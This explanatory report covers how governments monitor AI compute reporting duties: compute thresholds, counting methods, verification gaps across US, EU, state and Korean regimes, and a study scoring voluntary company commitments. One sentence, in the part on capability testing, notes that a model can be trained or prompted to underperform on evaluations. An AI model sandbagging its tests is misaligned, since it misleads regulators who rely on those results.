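# Who checks AI compute reports: how governments monitor and enforce reporting duties on AI developers

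## What is a compute reporting duty, and what does it need in order to work?

A compute reporting duty is a legal requirement to tell a public authority about the training of a very large AI model, or about a cluster of computers big enough to train one. The law sets this size as a number, called the compute threshold. Most such laws also place other duties on developers above the threshold, such as safety testing or reporting serious incidents. President Biden introduced the first working example in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. By then the European Union had adopted its own threshold in the AI Act of 2024, and several American states and South Korea have since passed laws aimed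 at the same small group of developers.

Most of these rules rely on the developer to add up its own computation, and to own up when the total is too high.

### What the threshold counts

Developers train a model by feeding it data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its output improves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and measures how fast a chip or cluster works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed.

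*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example. An Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres a few years ago, has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would therefore take about 53,000 chip-weeks, or 5,300 chips running for ten weeks. The American threshold of 10^26 would take ten times as many. Real runs need more chip-weeks than this, because no training run keeps its chips at top speed throughout. The share of top speed that a run achieves is its utilisation, and 40% is respectable.

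### Why regulators count compute

Regulators use compute as a stand-in for a model's danger, in large part for practical reasons. Nobody can reliably measure danger before a model exists, and the tests that developers and outsiders run afterwards follow no agreed standard.

One advantage of a compute reporting duty is that the developer knows early how much compute it will use. A frontier training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips, so the company has to budget for it in advance. An authority can therefore ask for notice early enough to act, for example by insisting on better security around the cluster before there is a finished model to steal.

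Compute is also expensive, so a compute threshold can exempt universities and small firms without anyone having to define a small firm. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark estimated in 2024 what it would cost to reach each of the two thresholds. Assuming Nvidia's H100 chip, a rent of $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, he got about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $69 million for 10^26. Multiplying by 1.5 to cover bugs and crashed runs raised the totals to roughly $10 million and $104 million. He expected the European threshold to cover more companies than its drafters had in mind. Compute has become cheaper since then. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years, which means a fixed threshold covers developers with smaller budgets over time.

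Training compute is also a rough guide to a model's capability. Researchers have found that models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors, a pattern described by scaling laws. Models with lower error rates tend to be better at real tasks, and more skilled models tend to have more scope for harm. All of these relationships are loose, and Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They would use it only as a first filter, much as the EU's Digital Services Act applies closer scrutiny to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, and would base decisions about the models it catches on proper testing.

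Another advantage on their list bears most directly on enforcement. They argue that outsiders can check compute, because the firm that runs a data centre can measure how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data. Legislators adopted the threshold but largely omitted this kind of checking. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) compared the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on figures that developers report about themselves. None had an independent technical way to confirm those figures or to establish that developers had disclosed every relevant run.

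### Models and clusters

A reporting duty can apply to a model or to computing hardware, and Executive Order 14110 covered both. It applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 total operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. It also applied to any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second whose machines were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. The Commerce Department's draft rule of September 2024 kept the 10^26 and 10^20 thresholds but raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

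A cluster running at a full 10^20 FLOP/s would reach 10^26 FLOP in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. At 40% utilisation it would take about a month. The authority can therefore use reports on clusters to identify who could train a covered model, and reports on models to identify who is doing so.

Clusters are much easier to find than training runs. A cluster is a building full of purchased chips that draws a great deal of power, while a training run happens inside the building and then stops. But the same building can also run finished models for paying customers, so a large cluster does not show that anyone trained a model there. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that every existing model threshold counts training compute, and none attaches a duty to the compute used to run a model afterwards.

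Some rules refer to an amount of computing power without creating a reporting duty. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued a rule that applies based on how much computing power a foreign data centre offers to companies based in China and certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are bound for such a data centre. The supplier must seek permission for the transaction, but nobody has to report on a training run.

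### "Voluntary" can mean several things

Writers on AI policy often use "voluntary governance" for any arrangement in which nobody checks on the developers. This usage obscures the differences between pledges, laws without compliance checks, and laws backed by investigators. Those differences become clear once a developer decides not to report.

A developer can go back on a voluntary pledge without breaking any reporting law. In Britain, for example, the AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with the companies, as Ansari notes, and a company that stopped cooperating would breach no statutory duty to take part. However, a firm that advertises a safety policy and ignores it may face a claim for misleading its customers.

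A legal duty without a checking procedure makes it unlawful not to report, but sets out no method for detecting a failure to report. California's SB 53 is close to this. It applies to developers above 10^26 operations, and each developer works out for itself whether it has crossed that threshold. The duty still has some force because SB 53 requires developers to have whistleblower protections, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and an employee who comes forward exposes the company to legal consequences that would not follow from breaking a voluntary promise.

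A legal duty with investigative powers goes further, because it lets an authority demand documents or examine the model. The leading example is the EU AI Act, under which the European Commission can require information from developers and evaluate their models itself.

Some of these rules are legally binding even though a company might get away with ignoring them, so it is a mistake to call all of this voluntary.

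### What an enforceable duty needs

The duty needs the following to bind a developer that has crossed the threshold and would prefer to hide it.

1. A countable trigger. Given the same facts, the developer and the authority should arrive at the same number. There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and laws differ on what to include. New York's adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains.
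2. A named party who must report. New York names whoever trains the model or begins to, and reserves its heavier duties for developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, passed $500 million in the previous year. The American draft rule of 2024 would also have reached companies that merely acquired or possessed a large cluster, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.
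3. A way to notice missing reports. The American draft had an interesting device here, which AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) summarises: covered companies with nothing to report would have had to affirm as much every quarter. A company could then no longer hide by saying nothing, since it would have to sign a false statement. The device does little about a company that the authority has never heard of.
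4. A way to test the reports that do arrive, using records that the developer did not write. Data-centre operators bill by the chip-hour, so their invoices are an obvious place to begin.
5. An authority with staff and access. New York has given the job to a new office inside its Department of Financial Services. The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, as WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported, a little over three months before the law takes effect. Staff from the wider department were already at work on it, and the governor promised more hires.
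6. A penalty that a large company would notice. New York's stops at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Set against Clark's $104 million for a run at the threshold, the first fine comes to about 1% of the cost of the computing.

Detection and fines depend on each other. A developer who thinks only about money multiplies the fine by the chance of discovery and compares the result with what it gains by not reporting. If the authority has no way to notice a missing report, that chance is close to zero, and raising the fine has little effect. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise states that a threshold is ineffective if regulators cannot tell whether anyone has reached it.

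### Why missing and false reports need different checks

Legislators can write a trigger, a named party and a penalty into a statute, but noticing missing reports and testing filed ones each require a separate mechanism. In a hypothetical example, the reporting threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and two companies, Alder and Birch, each train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Both use H100 chips. Under Clark's assumptions, each chip performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations per hour, so each run takes about 104 million chip-hours.

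Alder files a report but gives the figure as 1.2 × 10^26. The authority now knows the company and the model, and it can ask where the training took place. It then requests the billing records from the data centre's operator. A run of the size Alder claims would have taken about 42 million chip-hours, but the invoices list 104 million, so this one request is enough to show that the report is false.

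Because Birch files no report, the authority doesn't know which model or data centre to ask about. It has to work back from the hardware to the company by listing every cluster large enough for such a run and finding out what each one was doing. A cluster of 50,000 H100s has 108 million chip-hours available in ninety days, and a run just at the threshold needs about 35 million. To rule out a reportable run on that cluster in that period, the authority needs the operator to show that at least 73 million chip-hours went on other work. Even then, the run could have been spread over several clusters or a longer period.

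*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a proof like this, which it calls compute accounting. A developer would submit every workload in its data centres for verification and show that none belonged to an oversized run and that the operations add up to the full capacity of the chips. This demands far more than a request for one customer's invoices, and it still fails if Birch owns an undeclared cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore treats the search for undeclared clusters as a separate task from checking what the owners of declared clusters say they did.

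A regulator that audits reports well could still miss Birch, which files none, and one with a complete register of clusters could still accept Alder's wrong figure. A company that privately counts 0.95 × 10^26 when the correct figure is 1.1 × 10^26 will also file nothing, perhaps in good faith, and the regulator won't be able to tell it apart from Birch. New York's law covers both missing and false reports. The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer for not submitting a required report or for making false statements, according to the governor's announcement in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*.

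### The main regimes

The table is current to the end of November 2026. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms that New York took its compute and revenue thresholds from California. The Paypers describes the Illinois requirements as similar to California's, with independent audits added, but gives no compute figure. No comparable federal statute is in force. The FRONTIER Act, which is pending in Congress, would also cover only developers above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

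| Regime | Threshold | Who reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal, 2023 to 2025 | 10^26 operations for models; 10^20 operations per second for clusters | Developers and owners of large clusters | Order revoked January 2025; draft rule never finalised |
| European Union, AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Providers of general-purpose models | In force; duties on these providers since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
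| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Takes effect 1 January 2027; registration open |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Compute figure unconfirmed | Frontier developers | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, set by decree | AI businesses whose systems pass the threshold | In force since January 2026 |

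## How is training compute counted, and can an outsider check the figure?

A developer can count training compute from the model, by calculating how many operations the training required, or from the hardware, by calculating how many operations the chips performed. The developer has all the numbers for both calculations, but outsiders usually have only a few of them.

### Counting from the model

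For a standard language model, the calculation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which software splits the training text. The 6 comes from the way training works. Running a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The software then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

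The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives several examples of how to calculate training compute. A model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Ranking these two models by parameter count alone would therefore give the wrong order for training compute.

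The formula leaves out some computation, chiefly that needed to relate each token to the others in a long text. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this omission in *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. (Heim and Koessler's paper of nearly the same name is separate.) For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a fuller calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues consider a gap of about 6% small enough to ignore in most cases.

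A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, and only those count in the compute formula. A hypothetical model might have a trillion parameters, use 50 billion of them per token and train on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute would be 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below both the European threshold of 10^25 and the American threshold of 10^26. Using the full trillion parameters in the formula would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and wrongly put the model above both thresholds.

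### Counting from the hardware

The hardware calculation multiplies four numbers:

C = N × H × L × U

Training compute can be calculated by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the length of the run in seconds, and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed the chips actually achieve. Suppose a developer runs 60,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, for 60 days. At full speed they would perform 3.08 × 10^26 operations. At 34% utilisation the total is 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, and at 30% it is 0.92 × 10^26. A reporting duty set at 10^26 FLOP therefore applies to this run only if utilisation was above 32.5%, and the developer holds the logs needed to check that.

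Both figures are within the usual range for language models, which Erben and colleagues put at 20% to 60%. The percentages are this low because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish.

Utilisation also depends on which operations are counted. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later, and the European Commission does not count this repeated work. If the software repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token, of which six count. A cluster running at 40% of peak would have a utilisation of 30% if only the counted operations were included. In the example above, the chips would have performed 1.23 × 10^26 operations, and a developer under a rule with the European exclusion could correctly report 0.92 × 10^26.

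A chip's peak speed depends on the number format it uses. The 989 trillion figure is for 16-bit numbers, and chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally regardless of format, so a developer that switches to 8-bit training can perform more operations on the same chips in the same time.

### When the two methods disagree

In principle the two methods give the same answer. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 models from the database of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, but in the study's annex they recommend the harmonic mean.

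A regulator's choice of average usually matters only when a model is close to the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the hardware method gives 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP and the model method gives 0.85 × 10^25, which is a typical gap, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^25, just over the threshold, but the harmonic mean is 0.992 × 10^25, just under it.

The European Commission adopted neither suggestion and lets each developer choose its own method. Developers must document their assumptions and use their best judgement, but a developer close to the threshold has a reason to prefer whichever method gives the lower figure.

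### What belongs in the total

The formulas don't specify which work to include. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and its recitals mention pre-training (the main run on a huge body of data), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. As a general rule, the Commission says developers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

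The Joint Research Centre study proposed a narrower test. It would count work that directly updates the final model's parameters and work that produces training material specific to that model.

| Activity | Commission guidelines | Joint Research Centre study |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Count | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including rejected samples | Does not count if other models could reuse the data |
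| Generating public synthetic data | Does not count | Does not count |
| Reinforcement learning | Not named; the general rule covers parameter updates | Counts, including the attempts a model learns from |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | Does not count | Does not count, but running it during training does |
| Merging existing models | Training of all the combined models counts | Shared training counts once; for some designs, only the largest model counts |
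| Discarded experiments | Do not count | Do not count |

Generating synthetic data can add a lot to the total. The European Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, and it wants all 100 counted. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about two operations per parameter. If the generating model is as large as the one being trained, generating ten tokens for each one kept takes about 20 operations per parameter, while training on the kept token takes six. A developer that counted only the training compute, 6 × P × D, would miss more than three quarters of the total.

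Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data, because the same data can train many models and an auditor can't easily tell which parts of a dataset are synthetic, let alone which model produced them. These are good reasons to expect the figure to be hard to check, but weaker reasons to exclude this compute, since the Act's recitals explicitly name synthetic data generation.

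In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to favour the attempts that scored well. The attempts can use most of the compute. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, which used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 FLOP to train on it. A developer that counted only the parameter updates would have reported less than 0.2% of the total.

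The Commission's general rule seems to cover the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, because the model couldn't have learned without them and they look a lot like private synthetic data. But the annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name, as New York's law does, so a developer could argue that the attempts don't count.

Distillation, in which a developer uses a large parent model's outputs to train a smaller model, leaves a wider gap. Suppose training the parent took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and training the smaller model took 0.6 × 10^25, including the compute used to generate the parent's outputs. The parent's own training isn't counted towards the smaller model's total, so the smaller model stays below the European threshold even though much of its ability came from the parent. The parent would still need its own notification if the developer put it on the EU market.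 Erben and colleagues defend a similar exclusion for other helper models on practical grounds, since nobody can reliably work out how much of one model's training ends up in another.

The Commission counts compute for merged models more strictly than the study does. If a developer combines ten models of 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP each into a mixture of experts, the Commission's approach gives 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The study's approach counts only the largest model, which gives 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The study acknowledges that a developer could hide compute by merging models, but reports having seen no evidence of anyone doing so.

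Discarded experiments complicate any check that uses invoices. A company in Alder's position, with invoices for 104 million chip-hours and a report that implies 42 million, could reply that the other 62 million went on experiments it discarded. Under the European guidelines, this work wouldn't count toward the reported total. Some waste is normal, which is why Clark allows 50% for it. The authority would need records of the individual jobs to check the company's explanation.

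### The 30% margin near the threshold

The European Commission accepts an estimate if the developer judges it accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. This margin is harmless far from the threshold, because a model reported at 4 × 10^25 FLOP is over the European threshold even if the estimate is 30% too high.

The margin of error matters a great deal near the threshold. A developer that honestly estimates 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP may have used anything from 0.56 to 1.04 × 10^25, so its model could be over the threshold. One that estimates 1.2 × 10^25 may have used as little as 0.84 × 10^25. For any estimate between about 0.77 and 1.43 × 10^25, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold.

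The Commission's instructions on notification don't deal with this. A developer must notify the Commission if its compute estimate meets the threshold, and must keep monitoring its compute if the estimate falls short. A developer with an estimate of 0.8 × 10^25 doesn't have to notify as a precaution.

The Act's presumption applies to any model whose training used more than 10^25 FLOP, with no margin for error. A developer that estimates 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP when the true total is 1.04 × 10^25 has therefore crossed the threshold, even though its estimate is as accurate as the Commission asks. It is unclear how the Commission would treat such a developer.

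Monitoring the training run should make compute estimates more accurate, since developers make their first estimate before the main run begins, when they can only forecast utilisation. By the end they have logs and should be able to estimate compute with an error well below 30%. The Commission gives early estimates as one reason for the 30% margin, but it doesn't ask for a tighter figure once training is over.

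The count also continues after release. The Commission treats later development by the same company as part of the same model's life, so a model released at 0.92 × 10^25 FLOP crosses the threshold after three updates of 0.03 × 10^25 each. The crossing has no visible sign, and the company is supposed to notice it from its own running total.

An authority would learn most from compute estimates that fall just below the reporting threshold, but developers don't submit those. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must keep technical documentation that covers their computational resources, but they have to give it to the AI Office only if the office asks.

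### What outsiders can work out

Outsiders can estimate training compute from public information, but they may have to assume a value that determines whether a model crosses a regulatory threshold. In one of the Commission's own examples, the published documentation for an image-generation model gives 200,000 chip-hours on A100s but no utilisation. The Commission assumed 50% and got about 10^23 FLOP (1.08 × 10^23 from its inputs), and it generally treats models above 10^23 as general-purpose. At 40% utilisation, the result would have been 0.86 × 10^23, below that level.

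The same problem is larger for frontier training runs. Even if an outsider knew that a developer used 60,000 H100s for 60 days on a single run, utilisation could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, so the total could be from 0.6 to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. If the outsider didn't know the number format either, the upper end would rise to 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

Estimates like this are still useful. Erben and colleagues report that even when researchers have to guess some of the inputs, the two counting methods usually agree to within a factor of two. That is close enough to show that Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the European threshold and below the American ones, but not to distinguish a model trained with 0.92 × 10^26 FLOP from one trained with 1.05 × 10^26.

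These estimates depend on information that developers publish. Erben and colleagues found that, at the time of their study, DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models that had described its training methods and compute use in detail. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose, fell between 2024 and 2025. For the closed models released in 2026, an outsider has to guess most of the inputs to both formulas.

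Erben and colleagues suggest looking more closely at any model that performs far better than scaling laws would predict from its reported compute. This check takes few resources and doesn't require developers to reveal secrets, but it can't distinguish a developer that has found a more efficient way to train from one that has lied. The study cites DeepSeek's V3 model, trained on a cluster of only 2,048 chips, as an example of improving efficiency. A regulator relying on performance alone might well have investigated DeepSeek first.

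A regulator could also ask the developer for both counts and compare them. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance, and they suggest a third estimate based on the electricity used in training. These comparisons are good at catching mistakes but poor at catching fraud, because a developer that wants to halve its total can halve the token count in one formula and the utilisation in the other, and the two totals will still agree. Erben and colleagues accept that direct verification would require the regulator, or someone it trusts, to have access to the hardware.

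### Does it help that data centres are hard to hide?

*Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes licensing advanced AI models the way American regulators certify aircraft, treats this as a much smaller problem. It grades the obstacles to such a scheme as "shallow", "blurry" or "deep", and it grades training above the threshold without permission as shallow. Large runs need so many chips that only a few data centres can host them. These sites are very expensive, and inspectors could visit them. Cloud companies could also check who their customers are, which would make it harder to split a model's training between two providers.

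Part of this argument no longer holds because it relied on the cluster-reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, which lapsed with the order. But researchers can still find large data centres without a reporting law or the owner's help. Epoch AI tracks them using satellite images and permits. Erben and colleagues add that companies have little reason to build one enormous cluster to run finished models, because smaller sites closer to users do this more efficiently. A very large cluster therefore strongly suggests that someone is training a large model.

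A developer's chip count gives outsiders only a hint of what it has trained. Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. If all of them could work on one run at 40% utilisation, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in a little over eight days. Outsiders can therefore tell that Meta is able to train a reportable model, but they can't tell from the chips how many it has trained. The same is true of the cluster of 60,000 H100s. From outside, one run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP looks the same as two runs of half the size, neither of which would be reportable under a 10^26 rule.

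The argument that data centres are hard to hide also doesn't address underreporting. *Certified Safe* describes unsanctioned development as mainly a matter of developers underreporting the compute they plan to use, and a company can do that even if everyone knows about its data centre. The same chapter retells the story of Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests. Regulators could easily find the cars, but they learned about the devices in 2015 from an employee.

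The argument is much stronger against a secret site, and more so at higher thresholds. At 34% utilisation, reaching 10^26 FLOP in 60 days takes about 57,000 H100s, which are hard to hide. Reaching the European threshold in the same time takes about 5,700, which a company could rent or place in a larger data centre without attracting attention.

### Would a correct count catch the right models?

Even an authority with the exact compute figure for every model would be using compute as a stand-in for capability, and the two are less closely related than they used to be.

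Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. They also report that DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the later stages of training and got a disproportionate improvement in reasoning. Neither addition would make much difference to a total measured against a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26. A developer can now change what a model can do without changing its compute very much, though a large initial run still seems to matter, because small models that do well on one test tend to be less flexible across subjects.

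The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued more broadly against thresholds in 2024. As Erben and colleagues summarise it, she said that small models often beat larger ones, that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 had a clear scientific justification, and that any fixed number would soon be out of date. She also objected that the rules ignored data quality and better training methods, which account for much of the progress.

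Erben and colleagues concede much of this but defend thresholds for a more modest purpose, picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time so that regulators can examine them properly. A threshold used this way has to keep up with the frontier, though it doesn't have to mark the point at which models become dangerous. The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, compute at the frontier grows tenfold in about a year and a half, so they recommend reviewing the threshold every six months and raising the European one to 10^26 immediately.

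The Commission is legally required to adjust the threshold when technology makes it necessary, but it has been slow to do so. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. The study's forecast of how many models would pass the threshold by August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide a range to plan staffing around easily. *Certified Safe* expresses confidence that nobody could hide a large run, but it grades the decay of compute thresholds as a deep problem.

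Some critics want to raise the threshold because they think it covers too many models. Concern about small, efficient models is a reason to lower it, but a lower threshold would also cover many older models that nobody is worried about. Erben and colleagues prefer to raise it and deal with efficient models by other means. A higher threshold would also be easier to enforce because larger training runs are harder to hide, as the example of 57,000 chips shows.

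According to the study, compute thresholds would fail entirely if developers stopped enlarging their base models and instead improved them through later training that uses little compute. The study found no sign of this in 2025. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, which suggests that a newer and better model doesn't always use more. But this is only one pair of models, and OpenAI hasn't published the figures. A model can also use less compute than its predecessor and still be far above the threshold. If developers move their spending into reinforcement learning, the total will keep growing as long as the rules count the compute used to generate the model's attempts as well as the compute used to update the model.

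Leaving out inference, the work of running a finished model, is harder to defend. Models such as OpenAI's o1 give better answers when they use more computation on each question, and the training total doesn't include that computation. Erben and colleagues reply that inference happens downstream, after the developer's part is over, and so falls outside thresholds aimed at developers. That argument works when a customer builds a system around someone else's model, but it is less convincing for o1, since OpenAI designed the model to reason at length and sells it that way. Still, it's hard to see how a threshold could include inference, which, unlike training, continues for as long as people use the model and so has no fixed total.

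Regulators could test a model's capabilities directly instead of counting compute. Erben and colleagues point out that this is possible only once the model exists, and that a developer can train or prompt it to do badly on the tests. They would use test results alongside compute.

Their main answer to the problem of small but capable models is that the AI Act doesn't depend on compute alone. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. In principle this deals with most of Hooker's complaint, but *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that an internal Commission document had moved the designation criteria down the year's list of priorities. A highly capable model trained with 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP will get the extra scrutiny only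 if someone notices it and makes the case to the Commission for designating it.

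## Have companies kept their voluntary promises, and who checked?

Governments asked AI companies for promises before they made reporting mandatory. In July 2023, three months before Executive Order 14110, the White House announced eight voluntary commitments from seven companies. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Governments have sought several other sets of promises since, most recently in September 2026.

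| Instrument | Companies | What they disclose, and to whom | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 | Capabilities, limitations and safety tests, to the public; information about risks, to governments and other companies | No designated body |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 | How they manage serious risks, to outsiders | No designated body |
| G7 Hiroshima Process reporting framework | Any developer that volunteers | How they apply the G7's code of conduct, to the OECD | Companies answer for themselves |
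| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | Audit findings, to a committee of the company's own board | An outside auditor that the company hires |

### What the companies promised

In 2023 the companies agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect their model weights (the parameters a thief would need to copy a model). They also agreed to reward outsiders who found flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models, research risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that only the commitment to publish reports required companies to tell the public anything.

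The commitments set no numerical threshold for which models they covered. The July version covered models "overall more powerful than any currently released models", so it did not apply to new models that were only as good as GPT-4. The September version compared each new model with the company's own best model. Neither version mentioned an amount of compute, and a company could have met all eight commitments without telling anyone how much compute it had used.

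The Seoul commitments drew companies from more countries. The 16 signatories included Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China. Each promised to have a safety framework, a document explaining how it would manage the most serious risks from its models. The G7's code of conduct contains 11 commitments on matters such as risk management, security and transparency. Companies didn't sign it, unlike the other two, but they can report how they apply it, using a reporting framework run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

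### How the 2025 study scored the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question, making 480 judgements each. They gave the same answer on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people answering at random would agree on about half, so 76% is fair agreement but leaves plenty of room for dispute. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording.

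A company earned a point only if its own published documents showed that it had done what the question asked. The team used documents available by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

The companies earned 256 of the 480 possible points, an average of 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

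The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to produce evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better suited the first group's existing business. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. If the researchers are right, much of the high scores reflects things the companies would have done anyway.

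The scores for individual questions fit that explanation. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which is also how they advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with a government, the question closest to a compute reporting duty. Both had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, examine their models directly. There was no public evidence that the other 14 had shared information with a government.

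Protection of model weights scored worst, but the study gives its average as 17% in some places and 23% in another. The averages differ because Palantir's score is zero in the text and 100% in a table. The overall average rounds to 53% with either score.

The best result, 92% for labelling AI-generated audio and images, is inflated by companies that had nothing to label. Half the companies didn't make models that produce audio or images, and most of those got full marks. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%. If labelling is excluded, the overall average falls to about 47% across the remaining seven commitments.

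### What can a score based on public documents prove?

A zero in this study doesn't mean a company broke its promise. It may have done the work and published nothing, or published something the researchers' search missed. Companies can also have good reason to withhold details, since a full account of how they protect their model weights would help a thief. Even so, each security point went to at least one company, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the others could probably disclose more without putting themselves at risk.

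A point doesn't prove that a company kept its promise either. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect.

The companies judge their own compliance more generously than the researchers did. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave no credit for this because they counted only information that went beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

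A company can raise its score just by publishing more. The researchers accept this and consider it fair to the companies. But it seriously limits the study's use for enforcement, because the study measures how well companies document their conduct. An inspector checking the conduct itself would need records that the company hadn't selected.

Other evidence on the 2023 commitments is thinner. A year after the first signing, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original companies what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she too found more progress on testing and labelling than on sharing information. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Wang and colleagues used as the model for their method, is more recent, but it measures companies' general openness, not whether they kept these promises.

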